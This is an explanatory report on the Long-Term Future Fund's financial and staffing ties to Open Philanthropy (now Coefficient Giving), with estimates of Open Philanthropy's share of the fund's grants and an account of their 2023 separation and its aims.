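# The Long-Term Future Fund's reliance on Open Philanthropy money and its search for independent donors

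## What was the Long-Term Future Fund, and how was it tied to Open Philanthropy?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled donation fund that made mostly small grants to reduce the risk of global catastrophes, especially those caused by artificial intelligence. It opened in February 2017 and closed in August 2026. EA Funds, the organisation that ran it alongside three other funds, said when announcing the closure that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money and working time will do the most good.

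The largest funder in the same field is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One Open Philanthropy employee managed the Long-Term Future Fund when it opened, another chaired it between 2021 and 2023, and Open Philanthropy supplied part of its budget. In August 2023 the two organisations announced that they would separate.

### From donor to grantee

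The fund was meant to save donors work. Someone who wants to give well has to decide which cause matters most, which approach within it works best, and which charity taking that approach still needs money. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) described a simpler arrangement, in which donors pick a fund by its subject and fund managers choose the recipients. A host charity holds the donations, handles the legal checks and pays the grantees.

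At the launch, the managers picked charities they knew. The LTFF later began taking applications. Anyone with an early-stage project could send in a form at any time, without an introduction, and the managers evaluated the applications and voted on them.

The main argument for giving through a fund is that it has better information than a donor acting alone. EA Funds argued in 2026 that individual donors mostly hear about organisations with communications staff and established networks, which tend to need an extra dollar least. A fund that has read thousands of applications also knows about obscure organisations, and it can process small grants cheaply because it already has systems for due diligence and payment. EA Funds conceded that a few well-connected donors might still find better projects than a fund would.

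Most managers worked for the fund part-time. Zhang (2023), in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, introduced a team that included Zhang himself, who was a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities; Oliver Habryka, who ran the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong; Asya Bergal, the chair, who worked at Open Philanthropy; and Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds. In the comments, one manager estimated that the whole fund used about 1.5 full-time equivalents of labour to make some 250 grants a year. The reliance on part-time managers was partly deliberate. The outgoing managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they had wanted decisions from people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they were funding, such as safety research, policy or running an organisation.

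The fund's stated aim was to improve the long-run course of civilisation through grants for work on AI, pandemics and the promotion of longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight now. But it drifted towards AI, and its managers said at the end that it had been mostly an AI fund for several years. A typical applicant in 2023 was a junior researcher who had just finished MATS, an AI safety training programme, and wanted a few months' money to continue the project started there.

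The grants were small. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a usual range of $10,000 to $150,000, with grants above $300,000 rare. An earlier edition put the range at $5,000 to $200,000. The lifetime total works out to an average of about $42,000 per grant. The pace was uneven. Zhang reported about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022 alone, which would be more than a quarter of the fund's lifetime total if he and EA Funds counted the same way.

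The host charity was another link between the fund and its funder. EA Funds developed inside the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and split off from it in 2020, though both remained under a shared parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. By the time the LTFF closed, CEA was its host again. A host carries the legal risk of each grant, so its trustees have a legitimate interest in what a fund does, even if they never read an application.

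### Open Philanthropy and its weight in the field

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, four months after the LTFF opened (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures supplies the money, and Open Philanthropy finds projects for it to fund. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, for causes including global health, farm animal welfare and AI (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

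The new name came with a plan to serve more donors, which has had some success. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore still supplied roughly four-fifths of the money. The pattern looks similar for AI. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, with further money from other donors they advise.

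Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. Its spending has since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports spending of $168 million on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026, the month the LTFF closed, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work, ten times what the LTFF paid out in its lifetime.

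Manifund has compiled figures for the other funders. These figures are partly best guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | 232 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not given |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 88 |
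| Macroscopic | $30 million | not given |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | not given |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | 20 |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of this list, or about 67 percent if we exclude the $85 million of its $409 million that came from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The list leaves out several smaller funders, so both figures slightly overstate its share of the field, but no plausible correction would remove its large lead. Manifund calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in the space "by far", and the organisation does not dispute this. It wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published while it was still called Open Philanthropy, that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money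 for AI safety, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to see that more capable AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some.

The 2025 ratio is a poor guide to the years when the two organisations shared staff, because the LTFF gave unusually little in 2025. In 2022 it gave roughly $10 million, about a seventeenth of what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety in 2024. The gap within 2022 may have been narrower, since Open Philanthropy's spending was growing. The two were closer in number of grants than in dollars. One participant in Zhang's discussion, writing as a member of the fund, guessed in 2023 that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams made about as many grants as the LTFF did, each 10 to 20 times larger. The LTFF was therefore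 a significant funder for someone who wanted $30,000 to try out a research idea, even though its budget was tiny compared with Open Philanthropy's.

### Shared staff and a shared board

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) presented its funds' closeness to Open Philanthropy as an attraction. All the managers of its first four funds worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy, and CEA said this was no coincidence. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy managed two of them, the long-run future fund, which became the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and a fund for building the effective altruism movement.

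CEA gave two reasons for the choice. First, it respected these organisations' judgment more than anyone else's, so it thought that even the worst case, in which a donation merely added to Open Philanthropy's own spending in an area, would be a great outcome for the donor. Second, the managers would know what Open Philanthropy was about to fund, so they could use the pooled money to fill gaps it was leaving. These reasons are in tension, because a donor persuaded by the first has little need of a separate fund, while the second only works if the manager sometimes thinks his employer has passed over something worth funding. CEA acknowledged that relying on such managers might lose the benefit of more varied perspectives, and it hoped that one day anyone in the community could run a fund and compete for donors.

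Beckstead chose the fund's grants while working for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and he also helped govern CEA, the charity that housed the fund. He was a CEA trustee when the fund opened, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's profile page, *Nick Beckstead*, lists him as a board member of the parent charity and chair of CEA's American arm during his time at Open Philanthropy.

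By 2021 the LTFF had a committee and a chair, and it was now tied to Open Philanthropy through its chair, who worked at both. EA Funds gave the details in its August 2023 announcement of the separation. Asya Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and started work at Open Philanthropy in April 2021. She was due to step down as chair in October 2023, after about two and a half years in both positions. Max Daniel also worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), the sister fund that pays for effective-altruism community projects. He joined the EAIF in March 2021, became its chair in the middle of that year, was hired by Open Philanthropy in November 2022 and was due to step down as chair on 2 August 2023.

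Bergal and Daniel were both already chairs when Open Philanthropy hired them. CEA had recruited its fund managers from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and four years later Open Philanthropy was recruiting the people who ran the funds. This seems to reflect a small field with few experienced grantmakers more than an attempt to plant someone in a rival, although the resulting overlap is the same.

At Open Philanthropy, both chairs joined the team that funded the growth of the longtermist effective-altruism community, and both reported to Claire Zabel, the senior program officer in charge of that work. Zabel also sat on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation in the UK, the charity that EA Funds was part of. In that role she met Caleb Parikh regularly throughout his time as head of EA Funds, to hear how things were going and to advise him on anything from day-to-day problems to strategy. The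 trustee advising Parikh therefore also managed two of his fund chairs in their day jobs at Open Philanthropy, which was paying part of his grant budget.

It is harder to say how much influence this produced, and nearly all the evidence comes from people involved in the arrangement. EA Funds maintained that Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of what the funds did, but acknowledged that Bergal and Daniel saw a great deal. It also noted that Open Philanthropy employees worked for the funds as volunteers. A fellow manager, answering a question in Zhang's discussion, traced some of the LTFF's past dysfunction to Bergal's uncertainty about whether an hour on the fund was worth more than an hour at her day job at Open Philanthropy. The manager found this puzzling because the LTFF was so much smaller, so her fifth hour there ought to have counted for more than her fortieth at Open Philanthropy.

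Bergal's job at Open Philanthropy seems to have taken some of her attention away from the LTFF, which she chaired, and brought its applicants little extra money. Someone replying from the fund's side said that having a chair at Open Philanthropy had helped less than one might expect, because Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to evaluating whatever the LTFF liked but could not afford. Some people in 2023 had assumed that Bergal could simply pass such proposals to her employer. The existence of shared staff does not show whether the fund's managers shaded their judgments towards what Open Philanthropy would think.

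CEA, the LTFF's last host, also takes money from Open Philanthropy, and this tie outlasted the others. When Open Philanthropy answered questions about changing its name to Coefficient Giving, it said it would keep supporting organisations like CEA.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For part of 2022 the field had another very large funder, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. Its funding priorities were close to those of Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, and Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to lead it. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the Future Fund's staff resigned; the EA Forum's biographical entry *Nick Beckstead* cites the notice that he and his colleagues published.

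The collapse removed the one funder of longtermist projects that might have matched Open Philanthropy in size. Organisations that had counted on Future Fund money had to look for it elsewhere, and EA Funds observed that many of them now had to spend much more of their time raising funds. The LTFF was poorly placed to replace the lost money because donations to it had been falling for a year. Parikh put this down partly to poor returns on the crypto and technology shares that some of its donors held. He also wrote that since the Future Fund shut down, both he and Open Philanthropy had become keener on having a grantmaker that was visibly independent of Open Philanthropy.

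## How much of the fund's money came from Open Philanthropy?

Open Philanthropy probably supplied between a sixth and two-fifths of all the money the LTFF gave away. The best guess is a little over a quarter. Its share was larger in the fund's busiest years. The LTFF's chair put it at about 45 percent for 2022, and it was probably above half in the months after August 2023, when the two organisations were trying to separate.

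The range is wide because Open Philanthropy usually gave EA Funds one sum for both the LTFF and its sister fund, the EAIF, and the grant descriptions give only the total. The LTFF's reports narrow the range considerably, though some guesswork remains.

### What Open Philanthropy gave

According to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) payout report, the LTFF spent $1.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. To pay for that growth, its managers applied to larger funders. Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund* reported two large grants at the end of 2021, $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs application rounds to help donors decide where to give. Bergal guessed that donations from smaller funders would not be enough to support the LTFF's grantmaking from then on.

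These two grants add up to exactly $4,000,000. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy agreed to bring the total to $4 million and paid whatever the SFF did not, so its share that winter depended on how much the SFF gave. If so, another $100,000 through the SFF would have saved Open Philanthropy $100,000 and left the LTFF's budget unchanged. This would be an example of fungibility, where one donor's gift only frees another donor's money for other uses.

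The next record is a February 2022 award of $7,783,000 over two years, listed in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022). The award was for regranting, meaning the LTFF and the EAIF would choose the final recipients. It probably includes the LTFF's $2,583,000, because subtracting that amount leaves exactly $5,200,000 for the EAIF, and such a round remainder would be unlikely if the two sums were unrelated.

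Open Philanthropy made three more shared awards in 2023. Good Ventures specified that $150,000 of the February award was for operating expenses. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023) and *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023) mention operating expenses but don't give an amount. Each of the three awards consisted of two grants, but we can't infer from this how the money was split between the funds, because Open Philanthropy also made two grants in January 2025 and both were for operating costs (Good Ventures, *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)*, 2025).

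Some of the money never reached the LTFF's grant budget. The EAIF alone received $500,000 in October 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, and later received $4,929,000, which Open Philanthropy described as following its February 2022 support. Open Philanthropy also gave $573,000 for operating expenses. That grant is probably the "November 2022 support" that Good Ventures mentions in its description of the 2025 award.

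| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Part for LTFF grants | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | EAIF | none | Longterm Wiki |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 | LTFF and EAIF | probably $2,583,000 | Good Ventures |
| After February 2022 | $4,929,000 | EAIF | none | Open Philanthropy |
| Probably November 2022 | $573,000 | operations | none | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | LTFF, EAIF, operations | unknown, under $3,000,000 | Good Ventures |
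| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | LTFF, EAIF, operations | unknown | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | LTFF, EAIF, operations | probably $3,500,000 | Good Ventures |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | operations | none | Good Ventures |

The eight awards total $25.9 million. Of this, $5.4 million went to the EAIF alone, and at least $1.3 million paid for operations. That leaves $19.2 million from the four shared awards, and the disagreement about the LTFF's share is over how to divide this sum.

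EA Funds said the grants came with minimal restrictions, so the managers could spend Open Philanthropy's money much as they spent anyone else's. Open Philanthropy classed the grants as community building, the same area as the team Bergal had joined there in April 2021. When the LTFF applied for institutional money later that year, Bergal, its chair, was seeking a grant from her own employer in her own team's area.

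### What the LTFF gave away

The payout reports cover periods of different lengths, but together they account for most of the fund's spending. The report *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists grants of $982,469, and *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) lists another $2,081,577 for the rest of that year. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the largest total, with payments of $12.16 million over sixteen months. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) lists $5,363,105 for the next eleven months.

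| Period | Paid out | Grants | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.4 million | not given | $0.12 million |
| November 2020 to December 2021 | $4.7 million | 79 | $0.34 million |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.2 million | 327 | $0.76 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.4 million | 141 | $0.49 million |
| 2025 | $1.2 million | 20 | $0.10 million |

(The first two rows overlap by two months, and the 2025 figures are those that Manifund compiled.)

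Much of the growth came from rising demand. The LTFF received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Its managers recommended $13.0 million in grants between January 2022 and April 2023, somewhat more than the fund had paid by the time of the report. The amount paid is slightly uncertain because the report's heading gives a different figure, $12.6 million, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the shares calculated below.

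The LTFF paid out about $22.2 million from November 2020 to March 2024. EA Funds puts the fund's lifetime total at just under $35 million, which leaves about $12.7 million for its first three and a half years and its last two and a half combined.

The $35 million may not include grants that the LTFF kept out of its public database. Between January 2022 and March 2024, 65 grantees who received a total of $1.94 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The payout totals appear to include these grants. If EA Funds got its lifetime figure by adding up the database, it missed at least this much, and the true total is about $37 million. Open Philanthropy's share would then be one or two percentage points lower than it appears.

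### How large could Open Philanthropy's share have been?

The three 2023 awards come to $11.55 million. Even if the LTFF had received every dollar, that would be 33 percent of its lifetime total. Adding the whole February 2022 award brings the sum to $19.3 million, or 55 percent. So Open Philanthropy could have been the majority donor based on the totals Good Ventures published, and we need the LTFF's own reports to rule this out.

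Bergal's report is the most useful source for lowering the upper limit. If the LTFF received $2.58 million of the February 2022 award, the limit falls to $14.1 million, or 40 percent. We can also count less of the December 2023 award. In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would match donations, up to $3.5 million per fund, instead of making a fixed grant, so the December money was probably the match. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the LTFF's donors had given enough to receive the full match, which puts the LTFF's part of the award at $3.5 million. After we also subtract the $150,000 for operations, the upper limit is about $12.5 million, or 36 percent.

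The lower limit depends on how the EAIF and the LTFF split the February and May 2023 awards. If the EAIF received almost all of the money, the LTFF received about $6.1 million from Open Philanthropy over its lifetime, or 17 percent of what it gave away. If the two funds split the awards equally, the LTFF received about $9.3 million, or 26 percent, which is the best guess given at the start of this section.

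An equal division is only an assumption. Before 2023, Open Philanthropy seems to have given about $10.6 million to the EAIF and $2.6 million to the LTFF, and a similar pattern in 2023 would lower the estimate. Another piece of evidence would raise it.

Bergal and colleagues wrote that Open Philanthropy provided about 45 percent of the LTFF's funding in 2022. The fund gave away roughly $10 million that year, and 45 percent of that is $4.5 million, well above the $2.58 million in the only grant we can assign to the LTFF.

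One is that "funding" meant income. A grant of $2.58 million is 45 percent of an income of $5.7 million, and the fund would have covered the rest of its spending from savings. The numbers fit this reading fairly well. If the SFF grant also counted towards 2022, about $1.7 million remains from all other donors, or roughly $145,000 a month. In mid-2023, after a year of falling donations, EA Funds expected about $120,000 a month. The weak point is that the LTFF would have needed more than $4 million in savings at the start of 2022.

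Alternatively, Open Philanthropy may have given the LTFF a further $1.9 million in 2022. That might have been an early part of the award dated February 2023, in which case the upper limit already includes it. If it was separate, the upper limit rises to $14.4 million, or 41 percent, which would still make Open Philanthropy a minority donor over the fund's lifetime.

### Two statements from August 2023

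In the announcement of the separation, EA Funds wrote that Open Philanthropy had contributed "a substantial proportion" of the LTFF's and EAIF's budgets over the past year. It also wrote that most of the LTFF's funding had come from other sources. These statements are compatible, since a share of 45 percent, for example, would be substantial but less than half. The first statement also covers only a single year, while the second, which is undated, seems to cover the fund's whole history.

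We can roughly test whether Open Philanthropy supplied most of the fund's money. The LTFF paid out $16.9 million between November 2020 and April 2023. For half of that to have come from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF would have had to receive about 92 percent of the regranting money in the February and May 2023 awards, on top of its $2.58 million. If Open Philanthropy really gave $4.5 million in 2022, that share falls to about 62 percent. The first scenario is very unlikely and the second is unlikely. Both leave out the LTFF's grants from before November 2020, which predate the first Open Philanthropy grant on the list and so make a majority even harder to reach.

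So EA Funds' claim about the majority was probably true, but it covered donations since 2017 and gave donors little idea of how the fund was financing itself when the claim was made. In mid-2023 the managers were confident that they could give $1 million a month to projects above their funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which they would still approve a grant. Ordinary donations of $120,000 a month would have paid for 12 percent of this. The LTFF had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July 2023, about one month's spending at that rate. Without Open Philanthropy or a new large donor, it would have had to shrink to a fraction of its size within weeks.

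| Period | LTFF grants | Open Philanthropy's part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to December 2021 | $4.7 million | nothing, or $2.6 million | 0 or 55 percent |
| 2022 | about $10 million | $2.6 million to $4.5 million | about 45 percent (the fund's figure) |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.4 million | at least $3.5 million | about 65 percent |
| 2017 to August 2026 | just under $35 million | $6.1 million to $14.4 million | 17 to 41 percent |

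These shares are estimates, except for the 2022 figure, which comes from the fund itself. The 2021 share ranges from zero to more than half, depending on whether it includes a single grant that arrived around the new year. Zero is closer to the truth, because most of that money must have paid for grants in 2022.

The 65 percent for 2023 and 2024 is more interesting because Open Philanthropy and EA Funds were separating then. In a two-for-one match, the matching funder provides two-thirds of the matched money, however many other donors take part. Other donors needed to give only $1.75 million to draw the full $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The true figure might be lower than 65 percent if some of the match was still unspent in March 2024. Measured against the $6.3 million that the managers recommended in grants, the match comes to 56 percent. The true figure might also be higher than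 65 percent, because the LTFF was probably still spending its part of the May 2023 award. Either way, Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's spending seems to have risen during the transition that was meant to end the fund's reliance on it.

### Who paid for the staff and systems

The shares above cover only grant money. EA Funds also had to pay people to check applicants' eligibility, send payments and maintain its systems. It estimated these operating costs at about $700,000 a year for all four of its funds, and said a large part of them varied with the amount of grantmaking.

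Open Philanthropy covered the entire operations budget in the year before August 2023. The two operating grants of known size from around that time, $573,000 and $150,000, total $723,000, close to the annual cost. The 2022 grant was mainly for salaries of staff working on technology and grant logistics. The $602,000 grant of January 2025 was for similar work and came seventeen months after the two organisations announced that they were separating.

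Counting these costs barely changes the LTFF's percentages. In 2022 the LTFF accounted for about $10 million of the more than $35 million that EA Funds moved, so its proportional part of the operating costs was about $200,000. Adding that amount to both Open Philanthropy's contribution and the total raises Open Philanthropy's share for the year from 45 to 46 percent. Small grants cost more to process per dollar, so the LTFF may have used more than its proportional part. Even if it had used the whole $700,000, Open Philanthropy's share would be 49 percent.

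The practical effect was larger than the percentage suggests. A fund that is short of grant money rejects some applicants it would have liked to support, but a fund that is short of operating money may be unable to pay anyone. In 2022 and 2023 the LTFF had many donors for its grants and only one for its operations. This also benefited the other donors, because their gifts could go entirely to projects.

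### The other donors

The largest other donor that the LTFF named before 2024 was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on catastrophic risks for many years. He gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The LTFF had applied for $1 million to $1.5 million in early 2021, and Tallinn gave it $675,000 in the first half of that year (*SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2021). The $1,417,000 at the end of the year also came from him. It was the largest single sum in the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which lists another $699,000 from him for the EAIF.

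Tallinn's two gifts to the LTFF come to $2.09 million, about 6 percent of everything the fund ever gave away. The payment dates are a little uncertain. *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* counts $1.9 million in 2021 for four regranting organisations, including the LTFF and the EAIF, but the SFF's two announcements list about $2.8 million for those two alone. He may have paid some of the $2.8 million in 2022.

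Tallinn's money came through a different process from Open Philanthropy's. In an SFF round, several recommenders each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at every applicant, and they revise their estimates as they talk. The donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. Software then turns the estimates and weights into proposed grants, which the donors can adjust. The process tends to favour organisations that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes.

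Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, was also one of the six recommenders in the SFF round that produced the $1,417,000. The SFF's announcement gives no information about whether or how he rated his own fund. The LTFF's two biggest institutional gifts of 2021 thus both came from funders where someone who ran the LTFF also had a role.

The LTFF and the SFF also sometimes split costs. In early 2021 the LTFF granted up to $200,000 to David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety group at the University of Cambridge. Its managers expected the SFF to want to support him too, so they arranged for the first $120,000 of any SFF money for Krueger to go back to the LTFF. Tallinn then gave Krueger's group $1 million through the SFF, which presumably triggered the repayment.

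Other donors sometimes paid directly for projects that the LTFF had evaluated. The LTFF originally reported a grant of $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, run by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, but it ended up paying $200,000 and another donor covered the other $372,000. In several periods the managers also referred applicants to private funders. This money never passed through the LTFF's accounts, so the fund's totals understate how much money from donors other than Open Philanthropy its evaluations helped direct.

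Subtracting Open Philanthropy's estimated contribution and Tallinn's two gifts leaves between $18 million and $27 million of the LTFF's lifetime spending. Most of this probably came from the many individuals in the effective altruism community whom EA Funds credited with generous donations, though some may have come from institutions and large private donors that the payout reports don't name. Together, these donors gave the LTFF more than Open Philanthropy did.

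## Why did the two decide to separate in 2023, and what did they change?

Open Philanthropy staff suggested the separation. Earlier in 2023 they approached Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, with steps to make his organisation more independent of theirs, and worked closely with him on the changes he announced on 2 August. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, wanted another grantmaker to be able to disagree with it and was willing to pay for the transition.

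EA Funds said the goal was to be "legibly independent". The independence had to be visible to applicants because, even if the LTFF judged every application on its merits, they could reasonably suspect that a fund whose chair worked at Open Philanthropy would pass its opinions along.

### The six aims

Parikh listed six benefits he hoped for, including a greater diversity of perspectives among funders. If one organisation supplies most of the money in a field and undervalues some line of research, few people will get paid to pursue it. A second funder can correct the mistake if it sometimes reaches a different conclusion.

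He also wanted small and medium-sized projects to rely less on a single funder. This would help even if the LTFF and Open Philanthropy agreed about everything, because funders turn projects away for reasons unrelated to quality. In September 2023 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity in the discussion that Zhang hosted, said that only one person at Open Philanthropy worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for that research at the time. The grantmaker warned readers not to conclude that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

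Another aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. People who depend on one organisation for their next grant have a reason to keep criticism of it private, and a second source of money makes speaking up less risky. Parikh thought more open disagreement would benefit Open Philanthropy too. This is probably the hardest of the six aims to check, because nobody can count the criticisms people keep to themselves.

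Parikh also wanted EA Funds to feel less beholden to Open Philanthropy. He said several fund managers had told him that the funds should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker evaluating EA Funds thought necessary. Some of the pressure to defer therefore came from inside the funds, and Open Philanthropy could not remove it just by attaching fewer conditions to its grants.

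The separation was also meant to free EA Funds to pursue activities that it considered highly promising but that Open Philanthropy rated below the funds' existing work. But for the first six months, Open Philanthropy would match donations only while the funds operated "broadly similarly" to how they had before. Parikh expected to meet the conditions, but a manager who wanted to try something very different had a financial reason to wait.

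The last aim was to lower the risk that either organisation's actions would hurt the other. Parikh gave no example, but FTX had gone bankrupt nine months earlier, and its conduct had hurt its grantees. The LTFF could also hurt Open Philanthropy. If one of the LTFF's grants caused a scandal, critics could point out that Open Philanthropy employed the fund's chair.

### What changed and what stayed

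Both chairs agreed to leave, Max Daniel at once and Asya Bergal in October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone working at Open Philanthropy chair a fund in future, but added in a footnote that this was not a strong commitment.

The restriction applied only to chairs, so an Open Philanthropy employee could still serve as a fund manager. One reader praised the announcement for ending all overlap between the two staffs, and another pointed out that it had not.

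Replacing the chair was still a substantial change, because the LTFF's chair had much more influence than the other managers. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) described assigning applications, tracking deadlines and giving a second opinion on applications that only one manager had examined, which by then were most of them. Bergal, an Open Philanthropy employee, had therefore been checking a large part of the LTFF's decisions, and this would presumably stop after October.

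The overlap had some benefits that Parikh did not mention when he listed the drawbacks of ending it. Bergal wrote that reading the LTFF's applications had helped her see what Open Philanthropy might fund. Her experience at the LTFF had also led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster and to investigate some areas sooner. A chair with no job at Open Philanthropy would be less able to apply lessons from one funder to the other.

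Parikh's contact on the board of the Effective Ventures Foundation also changed. He would now meet a trustee who didn't work at Open Philanthropy, instead of Claire Zabel, who supervised both chairs. This was a modest step, since the board's powers stayed the same.

Those powers came up two months later in the comments on *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Zhang, Parikh and Bergal, 2023), which advertised Bergal's position. Zhang explained that EA Funds did its own fundraising and hiring and set its own strategy, but shared payroll, accounting and legal risk with the rest of Effective Ventures. A reader objected that the board could dismiss everyone at EA Funds and had previously been able to veto grants. Zhang accepted that the board could dismiss them but wasn't sure how much an unused power mattered.

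The third change was the two-for-one match, which would replace a fixed grant for six months. Open Philanthropy's opinion of the LTFF determines the size of a fixed grant, while the size of a match depends, up to the limit, on how many other donors think the LTFF is worth supporting.

One of the LTFF's managers said in Zhang's discussion that Open Philanthropy seemed not to want to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF, so the managers had done less work evaluating organisations that Open Philanthropy already supported. The manager hoped they would no longer need to limit these evaluations once Open Philanthropy was matching other people's donations.

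### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the separation

In her part of the announcement, which gave Open Philanthropy's view, Zabel said the goal was for the two funds to depend less on how Open Philanthropy viewed and evaluated them. The funds needed time to find other supporters, and she wanted them to be able to keep funding strong applicants in the meantime.

The match was meant to amplify the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and decided they were good places to donate, so Zabel warned readers not to take it as a strong endorsement, especially in the future. She said the funds had reasonable processes and had supported projects that Open Philanthropy often thought valuable but had not come across itself.

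Zabel described a balance between supporting other grantmakers in Open Philanthropy's fields, which would guard against its possible blind spots, and keeping the money for the projects it thought best. She expected that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the matching money on its own longtermist grants, so anyone who trusted its choices more than the LTFF's had little reason to welcome the match offer.

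A commenter suggested a less flattering explanation, that Open Philanthropy simply wanted to give EA Funds less money and was calling its withdrawal independence. The commenter compared the match to the large final grant Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice reform work.

Open Philanthropy's match offered the two funds up to $7 million over six months, slightly more than its February and May 2023 awards combined, so it was not a cut in the short run. Open Philanthropy also continued to pay for operations and recommended two more grants for that purpose in 2025. Zabel promised nothing after the six months but left open another match at a lower rate. By spring 2025, however, when Parikh and two leaders of CEA published *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Open Philanthropy was no longer paying for the funds' grants.

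The two explanations are compatible. If Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the LTFF was among its best options, letting other donors decide the amount would have appealed to it as a way both to encourage independence and to spend less later. Its staff would probably have been less keen on the plan if they had thought the LTFF was clearly better than their own grants.

### A question about diversity

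A reader asked Parikh how he would ensure that the separation led to more diverse perspectives. He answered that EA Funds had no explicit plans to increase the diversity of views among its grantmakers. It would not deliberately optimise against Open Philanthropy's perspective, though he expected the two to decide some similar cases differently. The managers were trying to find the most cost-effective grants according to their own worldview and explain that worldview to donors, rather than divide grants among all the community's views.

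Parikh added that the funds already had some variety of worldviews. The LTFF's managers disagreed a fair amount about which approaches to AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) were promising. He said he would keep the mix of worldviews in mind when hiring, but was mostly looking for grantmaking skill and good reasoning.

The reader replied that it was a little misleading, though unintentionally, to put diversity first in a list of benefits and then say it wasn't an explicit aim. Parikh called this fair and withdrew the opening line of his answer. He said he had probably misread the question and promised a fuller reply later.

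His original answer is defensible. A fund that picks projects because Open Philanthropy dislikes them still lets Open Philanthropy determine its choices, and it will probably choose worse projects. But if the LTFF hired people who resembled Open Philanthropy's staff and asked them the same question about cost-effectiveness, it could become completely independent and still fund mostly the same projects. The plan removed some obstacles to disagreement, but how much the two funders would disagree still depended on chance and on whom the LTFF hired.

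### The costs

Parikh expected EA Funds to spend much more of its time raising money. He estimated in the comments that the team spent about 100 times as long evaluating and prioritising grants as fundraising, and he admitted that he had put relatively little time into looking after donors.

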